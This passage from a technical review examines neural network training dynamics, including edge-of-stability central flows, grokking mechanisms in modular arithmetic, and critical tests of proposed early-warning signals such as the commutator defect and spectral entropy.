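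If the loss were quadratic, training would diverge. Instead, the sharpness drops below 200, the swings die down, the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. In the vision transformer, a second eigenvalue also gets near 200 at about step 3,600. Throughout, the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run.

Damian and colleagues had earlier traced the drop in sharpness to a term that a quadratic approximation leaves out. Let w now be the average position of the weights, u the sharpest direction, x the current displacement along it, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced position is approximately

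∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term drives the swings and changes sign with x. The last term depends on x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and subtracting it at each step moves the weights towards lower sharpness. Wider swings make this push stronger, which stops them from growing forever.

### Central flows

The individual swings are hard to predict, particularly when several directions oscillate at once and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore average over them. The mean of x is zero, so the middle term disappears. Writing σ² for the mean of x² gives an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow:

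dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Along the central flow it changes at the rate

dS/dt = −η∇S·∇L − ½ησ²|∇S|²

While the sharpness would otherwise keep rising, the first term is positive, and the swings must cancel it exactly. Setting dS/dt to zero gives

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L) / |∇S|²

So the current position on the slow path determines the size of the fast swings. If ordinary descent pushes the sharpness up four times as hard, with |∇S| unchanged, the swings become twice as wide. When several eigenvalues are at the edge, a similar calculation gives a covariance matrix in place of σ².

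For the vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to the weights from real training, while gradient flow, the standard approximation with very small steps, drifted far away. The formula also predicted the variance of the swings, including the separate variance along each of three directions when three eigenvalues were at the edge. Swings of variance σ² add about σ²/η to the loss, and with this correction the theory reproduced the smoothed loss curve. Cohen and colleagues obtained similar results with several other architectures.

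The derivation is informal, however, and the flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates. Large spikes in the loss can make it inaccurate, and small errors in the predicted variance can accumulate. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error.

### Slaving, but to millions of variables

Central flows are the nearest counterpart to Haken's slaving principle in ordinary networks. The slow variables determine the size of the fast ones. Averaging over the swings removes the fast variables but keeps their effect in the slow equation. In Haken's two-variable example, the slaved variable s similarly slows the growth of u.

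Unlike s in that example, which settles to a definite value, x never settles, and only its variance is predictable. The variance is also derived by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, a condition observed in training, whereas Haken's formula follows from the fast equation alone. Cohen and colleagues expect connections to the mathematics of slow and fast systems but leave them for future work.

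The larger difference is the number of variables that remain. The central flow is closed, since w determines σ² and its own future, but w has as many coordinates as the network has weights. Eliminating the swings along three directions out of millions simplifies the motion but doesn't reduce it to a few order parameters. The same applies to minibatch training, where the few sharp directions that looked like governing variables are fast, and the slow bulk directions number in the millions.

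The learning rate acts as an external control that sets both the network's speed along its path and the ceiling on the sharpness. Halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the ceiling from 200 to 400 and can send the network along a different path. But reaching the edge of stability is a poor warning of new abilities, because an alarm for the overshooting instability would have gone off in the vision transformer near step 2,900 and stayed on regardless of what the network was learning.

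The central flow equations apply only to full-batch training, which takes too much compute for large models. Researchers have seen similar oscillations with minibatches, where the largest stable sharpness is lower than 2/η, but deriving a central flow for minibatch training remains an open problem. Existing theories of the average path of minibatch training work only in special limits, such as a vanishing learning rate, and only once the loss is near zero.

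### Random walks look low-dimensional too

Researchers often look for governing variables by recording the weights throughout training and applying principal component analysis, which finds the axes that capture the most variance. Two axes usually capture most of the variance, but the same is true of a long random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) explained why in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

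When a random walk has far fewer steps than its space has dimensions, its steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them, so all such walks have the same shape. For a long walk, the variance along the k-th principal axis is proportional to 1/k². These terms sum to π²/6, so the first axis captures 6/π² of the variance, or about 61%, and the first 12 together capture about 95%.

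The walk's position along the first axis after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πt/n). It covers about 2% of its range in the first tenth of the steps and 16% in the middle tenth, so on a plot the walk appears to progress slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Plotting the second axis against the first gives a smooth parabola. Someone who took the first axis for an order parameter would mistake noise for a gradual transition.

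Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, after projecting the network's 25 million weights onto 30,000 random directions. The training paths looked very similar to random walks, but the first principal axis captured more than the 61% of variance expected for a random walk, especially near the end of training. This suggests that the network drifted in a consistent direction for long stretches. Only the variance above 61% is evidence for a preferred direction.

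Even a real excess does not show what governs training. In a valley, a random walk stops spreading along a direction of curvature h after about 1/(ηh(2 − ηh)) steps, which is about 5 steps when ηh is 0.1 and about 5,000 when ηh is 0.0001. Over a long run, the leading axes therefore tend to lie along the flattest directions, which may have no effect on the network's output.

When applied to recent updates instead of weights, the method can return directions along which the weights oscillate rather than drift. Zhou and colleagues used it this way to find the sharpest directions, because updates swing back and forth most strongly along them. With either input, the method doesn't test whether the directions it returns matter for learning.

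### Different networks make similar predictions on the way

Comparing networks by their predictions avoids many of these problems, because weight changes that don't alter the output have no effect on the comparison. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, starting weights and other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models. They described each model by the probabilities it assigned to the ten classes for all 50,000 training images, or 450,000 independent numbers.

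Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between these models, and 50 dimensions accounted for 98%. On test images, three dimensions accounted for 63%. In a smaller ImageNet experiment with 792 models, three dimensions accounted for 84% on training images.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure explained stress, which gives more weight to the largest axes than a share of variance does. On this measure, three dimensions would explain about 92% of a single long random walk. The stronger evidence is that so many different networks share the same few dimensions, since three dimensions would explain less than 0.1% for 2,296 independent random walks from a common starting point.

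Some similarity was inevitable, because the networks began near equal probabilities for all classes and most ended near the correct labels. But the networks also took similar detours from the shortest route between those points. Mao and colleagues then trained some networks on random labels first, which moved them far from the usual path. When trained on the correct labels, these networks quickly joined the same path as the others. This is closer to a test of slaving, because it shows that differences in the starting predictions die out while progress along the common path continues.

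Architecture affected the path most, while learning rate and batch size had little effect. Larger residual networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones but covered more of it per step. This suggests that observing a small network might help forecast a larger one's path, at least on a task like this.

However, a common path does not by itself warn of a jump, because the first dimension mostly reflects how close the predictions are to the correct labels, which the loss already measures. Mao and colleagues also found that progress along the shortest route from equal probabilities to the correct labels correlated strongly with training error (R² = 0.95). To warn of a jump, some other coordinate would have to move while the loss was still flat, and the study did not test for that.

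### Directions that training leaves unchanged

Slaving, in which a few slow variables determine the rest, also implies that training should erase most small differences in starting weights. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how such differences develop in a network with 4,810 weights that learned to recognise small images of digits. They computed the training Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each starting weight on every final weight. Its singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks a small difference.

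Training magnified differences in the starting weights along about 500 directions and shrank them along about 750. It left them virtually unchanged along about 3,000 directions, nearly two thirds of the total. Changes along these 3,000 directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, although they did affect predictions for random noise. The directions were similar for different starting weights, and even for shuffled labels, but nearly disappeared when the training images were noise.

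Belrose and Scherlis also call these directions the bulk, but Song and colleagues use the term for a different subspace, which contains everything outside the few sharpest directions, including the directions along which the network learns. The network could not learn when Belrose and Scherlis confined training to their roughly 3,000 unchanged directions, but it learned about as well as usual when they confined training to the remaining directions.

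Much of the apparent simplicity of training therefore comes from weights that the task never moves, rather than from weights that follow a few slow variables. The network trained well when restricted to about 300 of the directions along which differences shrink, so it can learn with far fewer than 4,810 adjustable numbers. But 300 is far more than the few that Haken had in mind, and ordinary training also moves the weights in other directions.

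## Grokking: what changes during the wait

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on unseen data only much later. In one case, researchers have worked out what the finished network computes, so they can look for the same computation in earlier versions that still do poorly on unseen data.

### The modular arithmetic experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. It trained on half of the equations and had to complete the other half.

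Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step one million. The rise looks abrupt in the published curve because the time axis is logarithmic. It actually took more steps than the delay before it, so this famous run shows a very long delay but not a capability jump in the strict sense.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a table of permutations of five items, with 25% to 30% of the entries used for training, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes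 to the training method. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which some of the explanations below have difficulty accounting for.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 steps.

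The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A smaller case, 5 + 4 modulo 7, shows how. Each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257° and 4 at 206°. Together they make 463°, which is 103° after one full turn, the position of 2. To combine the angles, the network multiplies sines and cosines according to the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

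where w is the angle per unit. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

With only one circle of 113 numbers, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's 1 for a confident choice. The network therefore uses five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

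Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four networks trained from other random starting weights learned the same algorithm but used different frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

These deletions also provide two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the output except the key frequencies and a constant, so it falls as the rotation algorithm starts to work. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. It rises when the network starts computing the answers to the training examples instead of relying on memory.

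| Phase | Training steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. The rotation circuit forms over about 8,000 steps. The test loss hardly changes during those steps because the memorising components still interfere on unseen pairs. It drops when weight decay removes those components.

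The restricted loss changes long before the jump, but nobody could have used it to forecast this run, because computing it requires the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues identified these from the finished network, and the next network will use different ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers typically derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

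Knowing that the circuit has begun to form is also not enough to predict when the jump will happen. All five networks had finished memorising by about step 1,400, yet they grokked at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict this timing. They do report one encouraging control run without weight decay, in which a variant of the excluded loss did not rise and the network did not grok.

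### Weight norm as the slow variable

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that the weight norm, the length of the vector of all weights, governs the wait. They held the norm at a series of values and minimised the training loss at each. The training loss was low at every norm above a certain size, but the test loss was low only around one value, w_c. A network with overly large weights can thus fit its training data quickly, but its norm must shrink before it does well on new data. If weight decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ and nothing opposes it, going from w₀ to w_c takes a time

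t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

In modular addition, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to the weight decay over a roughly hundredfold range.

The formula explains that proportionality better than it explains the length of the wait. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay removes 0.1% of every weight per step. On its own, this would halve the norm every 693 steps and shrink it about 3,000-fold during circuit formation. The norm shrank far less than that, so the training loss must have nearly offset weight decay. In the fuller analysis by Liu and colleagues, the network moves slowly along a boundary where the two effects nearly balance.

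Directly changing the weight norm can also affect grokking. Keeping the norm at a small constant value from the start almost eliminated grokking in modular addition. Enlarging the starting weights produced grokking on 1,000 MNIST digits, where it does not normally occur.

But a network can grok without its weight norm falling. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked while its norm rose, so an alarm based on a falling norm would have missed the jump.

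### Efficiency and the critical amount of data

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. The memorising circuit forms faster, but it must store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. Above a critical dataset size, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts weight towards it.

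This account led to the prediction that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair in the addition table and then on subsets of various sizes. Final test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the subsets became smaller than a critical size. That size was almost the same at every strength of weight decay, also as predicted. In these networks, the amount of data therefore determines which solution the network ends up with, while weight decay affects how long the change takes.

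Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of this size, and at least six finished with middling test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully. A forecaster who knew the critical size could say whether a jump was possible, but would have little idea when it would happen. Networks trained near the critical size also make poor controls for testing a warning signal, because they may still jump.

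Varma and colleagues regard their explanation's dependence on weight decay as its biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a bias toward efficient circuits, but a weaker one than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slow but possible.

### From lazy to feature learning

Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to an initial phase of lazy training, in which the weights change so little that the network's output is approximately a linear function of those changes. During this phase, the network combines the features it had at random initialisation instead of learning new ones. If those features suit the task poorly, it can fit the training examples without generalising. The test loss falls only when the network learns better features, which takes longer.

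The experimenter can control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. With a large α, tiny weight changes can fit the data, so the features hardly change. On MNIST, lowering α while keeping the starting weights the same made grokking gradually disappear. The same happened in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This suggests that large starting weights cause grokking by making training lazy, not through their norm itself. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, which smaller starting weights or larger targets can correct.

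In the simplest network of Kumar and colleagues, whose target is the square of one hidden projection of the input, two averages over the hidden units form an exactly closed set under gradient descent. They are the mean weight vector and the mean of the products of pairs of weights. Their current values determine the test loss and, for a given training set, their own later values. This works because each hidden unit applies the function h + εh²/2 to its signal h, and the slope of this function is linear in h. The set is large, though, with 5,150 numbers for 100 inputs, however many hidden units the network has.

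One part of that test loss measures how poorly the learned features match the target, and it falls late, when the network groks. This part explains the delay but gives no independent warning, because anyone who knows the target well enough to compute it can measure the test loss directly.

Learning new features can't fully explain grokking either. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, where the features are fixed.

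*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) brings the lazy-to-rich account close to Haken's slaving principle. The network first converges quickly to a solution that fits the training data, then drifts slowly among such solutions towards one with a smaller norm. The fast variable is the distance from the set of solutions, and the slow variable is the position within that set. However, the slow motion has very many dimensions, as does the central flow at the edge of stability.

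### A first-order transition?

Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition and, if so, what kind. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists claims that it is a first-order transition, a critical phenomenon, or a slow, glass-like relaxation rather than a phase transition.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) developed the first-order account by replacing the many interactions in a two-layer network with averages, as physicists do for magnets. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises the resulting energy landscape as having one valley for memorising and another for generalising. As regularisation or training time increases, the generalising valley becomes the more stable one and the order parameter jumps. The theory also produces mixed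 phases and hysteresis, where the switch happens at a different point in each direction.

The experiments of Varma and colleagues show a possible sign of hysteresis. Networks that had already learned to generalise kept that ability on datasets much smaller than any on which grokking from scratch had been shown at the time. But the same gap would appear if grokking from scratch on small datasets just took a very long time, and the runs that generalised after millions of epochs point to that simpler explanation.

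If grokking is a first-order transition, like the freezing of supercooled water, the network needs a random push to leave the memorising state, and its recovery from small disturbances need not slow beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the run by Nanda and colleagues, who used the full training set at every step and so had no minibatch noise to provide the push. Their network most likely left a state that was already unstable, or never came to rest.

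### Two solutions that exchange stability

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found grokking in a model simple enough to solve. Two classes of points differ clearly along one axis and have random noise in d other directions. In an equivalent version, all N training points have the same label, their coordinates are random with standard deviation σ, and the model computes

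f(x) = S·x + b

where S is a vector of d weights and b is a single number called the bias. A negative f is the correct answer. The general solution is to make b ever more negative, which classifies every possible point correctly. The overfitting solution uses S to put the training points on the correct side of a boundary, which helps little with new points.

The solution that training reaches depends on λ = d/N, the number of noise directions per training example. If all the training points lie on one side of some plane through the origin, S can fit them by itself, and overfitting never goes away completely. By an old theorem, the probability that the points lie this way equals the chance of fewer than d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. For 1,000 points, it is less than 0.1% in 450 dimensions, 50% in 500 and over 99.9% in 550. In very large datasets, it switches from 0 to 1 at λ = 1/2. Below that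 value, S approaches a finite limit while b keeps falling, so test accuracy eventually becomes perfect. Above it, both grow without limit and test accuracy levels off below 100%.

A version with only two training points shows where the delay comes from. Measured in units of σ, one point is at −1 and the other at g = 1 − 2λ. For λ just below 1/2, g is small and positive. S stops changing when the pulls of the two points balance, at

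S = ln(1/g) / (1 + g)

As λ approaches 1/2, this value grows without limit. A large S gives many new points the wrong sign until b is large enough to compensate. For 95% test accuracy, the size of b must reach 1.645 times S. b grows only logarithmically with time, because the gradient shrinks as the training loss falls. The wait is therefore roughly proportional to g^(−1.645), so each tenfold reduction in g makes it about 44 times as long.

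The noise must also be strong. Increasing σ makes S settle faster without speeding up b, so the model overfits first and generalizes later. With weak noise, S and b grow together and there is little delay.

Beck and colleagues call this critical slowing down, and the two-point model agrees near λ = 1/2. If we divide out the gradient's decay, S returns to its resting value at a rate nearly proportional to g, which falls to zero at the threshold. The final test accuracy drops gradually from 100% as λ rises above 1/2, so the transition is continuous, whereas the first-order account has a jump.

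The slowing is of little use to a forecaster watching one run, because the data fix λ before training begins. Recovery slows as the gradient fades in every run below the threshold, including those with hardly any delay. Measuring the data is more useful, because a standard calculation can show in advance whether the points lie on one side of a plane, and so whether the model will generalise perfectly.

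Beck and colleagues conjecture that, in modular arithmetic, the fraction of the table used for training plays the role of λ. Power and colleagues found a steep rise in waiting time on small datasets. This is consistent with the conjecture but does not establish it, because a linear model has no counterpart to the rotation circuit.

### Cascades in the gradient

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, looked for a collective change by comparing networks of different sizes. The method takes the gradient at one training step and places its N components on an artificial random network of links. Any component above a threshold passes part of its value to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold as well. Wang measured the largest such cascade in networks of six widths and fitted the relation

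largest cascade ∝ N^D

Independent random numbers give D = 1. In transformers learning addition modulo 59, D was about 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after it. The largest network was about 17 times the size of the smallest, so its largest cascade was about 24 times as large as the smallest network's before grokking and about 14 times as large after it.

Wang used runs that had not grokked by the end of training as negative controls, and D stayed above 1 in these runs. At epoch 100, D was already about 1.02 in the grokking runs and 1.75 in the others. Wang concludes that D gives 100 to 200 epochs of warning.

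This conclusion is too strong. The control runs included other network widths, so size could account for some of the difference. Grokking times ranged from 29 to 3,000 epochs, so some networks may already have grokked by epoch 100. The crossing of D = 1 also appears only when each run's time axis is aligned to the moment that run grokked, which a forecaster does not know in advance. Wang found no clear crossing on an ordinary time axis.

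One also cannot compute D for a single network, because it describes how cascades change with network size. Another control compared training with and without interference from the cascade procedure, and D differed by up to 0.14, more than its distance from 1 either before or after grokking. In the second task, XOR, D crossed 1 in the opposite direction, but XOR has only four possible inputs and no unseen data, so it cannot show delayed generalisation. The study offers a possible description of grokking across network sizes, but it does not yet provide a way to warn of grokking during a training run.

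## Grokking: tests of proposed warning signals

The restricted loss starts to fall thousands of steps before a network groks, but computing it requires the finished network. Researchers have since proposed signals that a developer could compute during training, from the gradients, the recent weight updates, the internal activations or the loss curve. Published lead times range from a few hundred steps to more than 100,000. Much of that lead comes from how the studies measure it, and the signals have done poorly when tested against suitable control runs.

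### The commutator defect

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on minibatch A and then one on minibatch B, while a copy takes the same two steps in the opposite order. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposed using the distance between the two results as a warning. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the resulting weights and g_A and g_B the gradients on the two minibatches, the commutator defect is

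D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

with the step size η fixed at 0.001, whatever the learning rate of the run. For small steps this is approximately

D ≈ |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / (|g_A| · |g_B|)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians on the two minibatches. If the loss had no curvature, the order of the steps would make no difference and D would be zero. Xu therefore takes a rising defect as a sign of growing curvature.

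The gradients in the denominator complicate this reading. With a single weight w and two quadratic losses whose minima are at a and b, the curvatures cancel and the defect is D = |a − b| / (|w − a| · |w − b|). If the minima are at 0 and 0.1, moving w from 10 to 1 raises the defect 110-fold at constant curvature. With many weights, the curvature matters, but the defect can still rise because the gradients shrink faster than the curvature. Gradients shrink in any network that fits its training data, whether or not it later generalises.

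Each measurement takes four gradient computations. Xu repeats it five or nine times with fresh minibatches and keeps the median. Five repeats add 20% to the run's gradient computations if done every 100 steps, and 4% if done every 500. The alarm goes off when the median defect is above 20 and also more than ten times its starting level, which is the median of the first three measurements.

### Lead times on three tasks

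Xu first tested the alarm on six operations modulo 97, using transformers with about 290,000 weights. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked, while a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab never did. In all 12 grokking runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. These runs took about 1,900 to 3,400 steps to grok, depending on the operation.

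A second paper, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), extends the test to two language-like tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and it learned from 2,048 examples. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of brackets and reports how deeply they are nested at each position, and it learned from only 50 strings. For all three tasks, Xu varied the learning rate at least a hundredfold and fitted the relation

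lead time ∝ T^α

where T is the step at which the run grokked.

| Task | Runs | Runs that grokked | Runs in the fit | Exponent α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 108 | about 72 | 43 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| SCAN | 13 | 12 | 11 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Dyck | 16 | 15 | 15 | 1.13 | 0.91 |

(Xu counts 14 runs in the Dyck fit, but the published exponent requires all 15.) An exponent above 1 means that the warning covers a larger share of the run in slower runs. At the slowest learning rates, the warning came when 95% to 97% of the time to grokking remained.

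The fits leave out runs without a usable alarm. One SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without triggering the alarm. In modular arithmetic, the same four operations grokked at all six learning rates, for a total of about 72 runs, but only 43 had a detectable onset. The others were probably at high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60, close to the alarm's threshold.

Lead times also depend on what counts as grokking. In the main analysis of the Dyck runs, Xu counts a run as having grokked once test accuracy has reached 98% in three consecutive checks. For the three runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the average lead is then about 4,700 steps. In a later analysis with the same seeds and settings, Xu uses the first step at which accuracy reaches 95%, and the average lead drops to 800 steps. The network had therefore already reached 95% accuracy for most of the 4,700-step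 lead.

### A fixed alarm fits just as well

Lead time is T minus the step of the alarm, so an alarm that always comes at some early step c has a lead of T − c, which is almost the same as T in slow runs. On logarithmic axes, the slope of T − c against T is T/(T − c), which is always above 1. So an alarm that measures nothing also produces an exponent above 1 and a close fit. On the 11 SCAN runs, an alarm that always goes off at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for the defect.

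A forecaster has to predict the jump from the alarm. On SCAN, the logarithm of the alarm step explains only about 56% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time. The learning rate accounts for part of that 56%, since a lower rate tends to delay both events, and the developer already knows the learning rate. Among runs that share a learning rate, the alarm adds little information about when grokking will occur.

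| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Grokked at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 / 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,800 / 4,000 / 16,000 |
| SCAN, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 14,500 / 14,000 / 27,000 |
| Dyck, 10⁻³ | 200 / 200 / 200 | 2,900 / 4,400 / 7,500 |
| Dyck, 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 / 9,000 / 13,500 | 44,000 / 32,000 / 29,000 |

Two SCAN runs with an alarm at step 1,500 grokked 12,000 steps apart. In the slower Dyck runs, the order is reversed, and the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. The Dyck exponent is above 1 only because of one run, in which the alarm came 200 steps before grokking. Without that run, the exponent is 0.97.

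### Runs that never grok

Besides failing to predict when a network will grok, the alarm may also fail to predict whether it will. In the two operations that never grokked, the defect rose to between 30 and 50 times its starting level, well past the factor of ten in the alarm rule. This rise also passes the absolute limit of 20, unless the starting level was below about 0.4 to 0.7. Xu concludes that the onset is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Networks trained on the other four operations without weight decay showed a comparable rise and did not generalise.

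The defect eventually reached at least 513 times its starting level in the operations that grokked and at most 47 times in those that did not. A threshold of 50 times the starting level would separate the two sets in hindsight, but Xu found that the curves overlap early in training, before any network has grokked. Combining the defect with other geometric measurements did not predict which operations would grok either.

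The second paper nevertheless reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay. Xu means by this that none of the controls grokked, so the alarm may still have gone off in some of them.

### Does changing the defect change grokking?

In modular arithmetic, Xu pushed the weights every 50 steps along the direction in which the two update orders differed, by up to 500 times the size of a normal step. All 27 runs, including some with pushes in random directions, grokked at about the usual time. The defect therefore fails the test of control on this task.

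Xu also weakened the part of each gradient outside the 16 directions along which the weights had moved most in an earlier run. Removing three quarters of that part delayed grokking by 20% to 25%, whereas the same treatment with 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing all of it prevented grokking, but so did confining the network to 16 random directions. The failure to grok therefore shows only that 16 directions out of 290,000 are too few. Even partial removal restricts learning in general, so it cannot isolate the role of the defect.

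On SCAN, adding noise to the updates brought grokking forward to about step 8,500. Xu describes this as a 32% gain over the fastest untreated run, but that run grokked at about step 9,500, so the gain is 11%. The slowest untreated run took 17,500 steps. A single large push along the defect's direction prevented the network from grokking within its training budget.

Such a push did help on the Dyck task, where grokking came at step 1,500 instead of 2,900. Removing the gradient outside the chosen directions delayed it to step 4,500, but that is within ordinary variation, since untreated runs at that learning rate took 2,900 to 7,500 steps. The speed-up is more interesting, but establishing it would require several seeds per condition.

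### The spectral gap between recent updates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, looks for a warning in the weight updates themselves. Stack the last few updates as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, which measure how much of the recent movement lies along each of its main directions. The proposed signal is the gap

g = σ₂² − σ₃²

When this gap is small, the second and third directions are nearly interchangeable, and a slight disturbance can rotate one into the other. Xu used windows of 3 to 10 updates and found that, by the time of grokking, the gap had shrunk an average of 40-fold on modular arithmetic, 33-fold on Dyck and 43-fold on SCAN.

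According to the paper's summary, changes in the gap preceded every grokking event, and grokking occurred in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without it. These figures show that weight decay matters for grokking, which was already known. They are not detection and false alarm rates for the gap.

Xu calculates the decline by dividing the gap's highest value before grokking by its value at the grokking step. A forecaster does not know that step in advance, and a run that never groks has no such step. Almost any fluctuating quantity will also be below its earlier peak at any given step. The gap shrank in the Dyck and SCAN controls too, though more gradually, and Xu sets no threshold for separating a gradual decline from a sharp one.

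The size of the updates also affects the gap. Halving every update cuts g to a quarter, so lowering the learning rate by a factor of 6.3 would reproduce the average 40-fold decline even if the directions of movement stayed the same.

Ratios of singular values avoid this problem. In modular arithmetic, Xu measured the ratio of the singular values on either side of the most prominent gap early in training. It averaged 1.40 in runs with weight decay and 2.58 in runs without. The ratio clearly separates the two groups, but the developer already knows whether a run uses weight decay. The two operations that fail to grok despite weight decay would be a harder test, but Xu's tables for the gap cover only the four that grok.

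Xu also tracked such a ratio in a language model with 51 million weights, where it changed about five windows after the loss did. Another test, which Xu calls a causal intervention, uses gradients from nine points in a single run to estimate how much each direction contributes to learning. Because the test does not alter the training, it does not show whether those directions control learning.

### The entropy of the activations

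Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's activations spread over the available directions. Let p_k be the share of the variance in the last hidden layer that lies along the k-th principal direction, out of d. The normalised spectral entropy is

H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln d

H is 1 when all directions have equal variance and 0 when one direction has all the variance. The networks have d = 128, so H = 0.61 corresponds to variance spread evenly over about 19 directions. Measuring H every 200 steps adds less than 1% to the training time, so it takes much less compute than measuring the defect.

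Truong and colleagues trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the table. The entropy fell from about 0.78 to about 0.61, and the networks grokked after 14,360 steps on average. They report that the entropy in every run crossed a critical threshold of 0.609 before the network grokked, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

However, 0.609 is the average entropy at the grokking step, so roughly half of the runs should still be above it when they grok. In five further runs, the values at that step were 0.607, 0.617, 0.555, 0.654 and 0.621, so an alarm set at 0.609 would have missed three of the five jumps. The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which is triggered when entropy drops by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps. This rule worked in all ten addition runs, but in only five of ten runs on permutations of five items.

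Unlike Xu, they also forecast the time remaining, using the fitted formula

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

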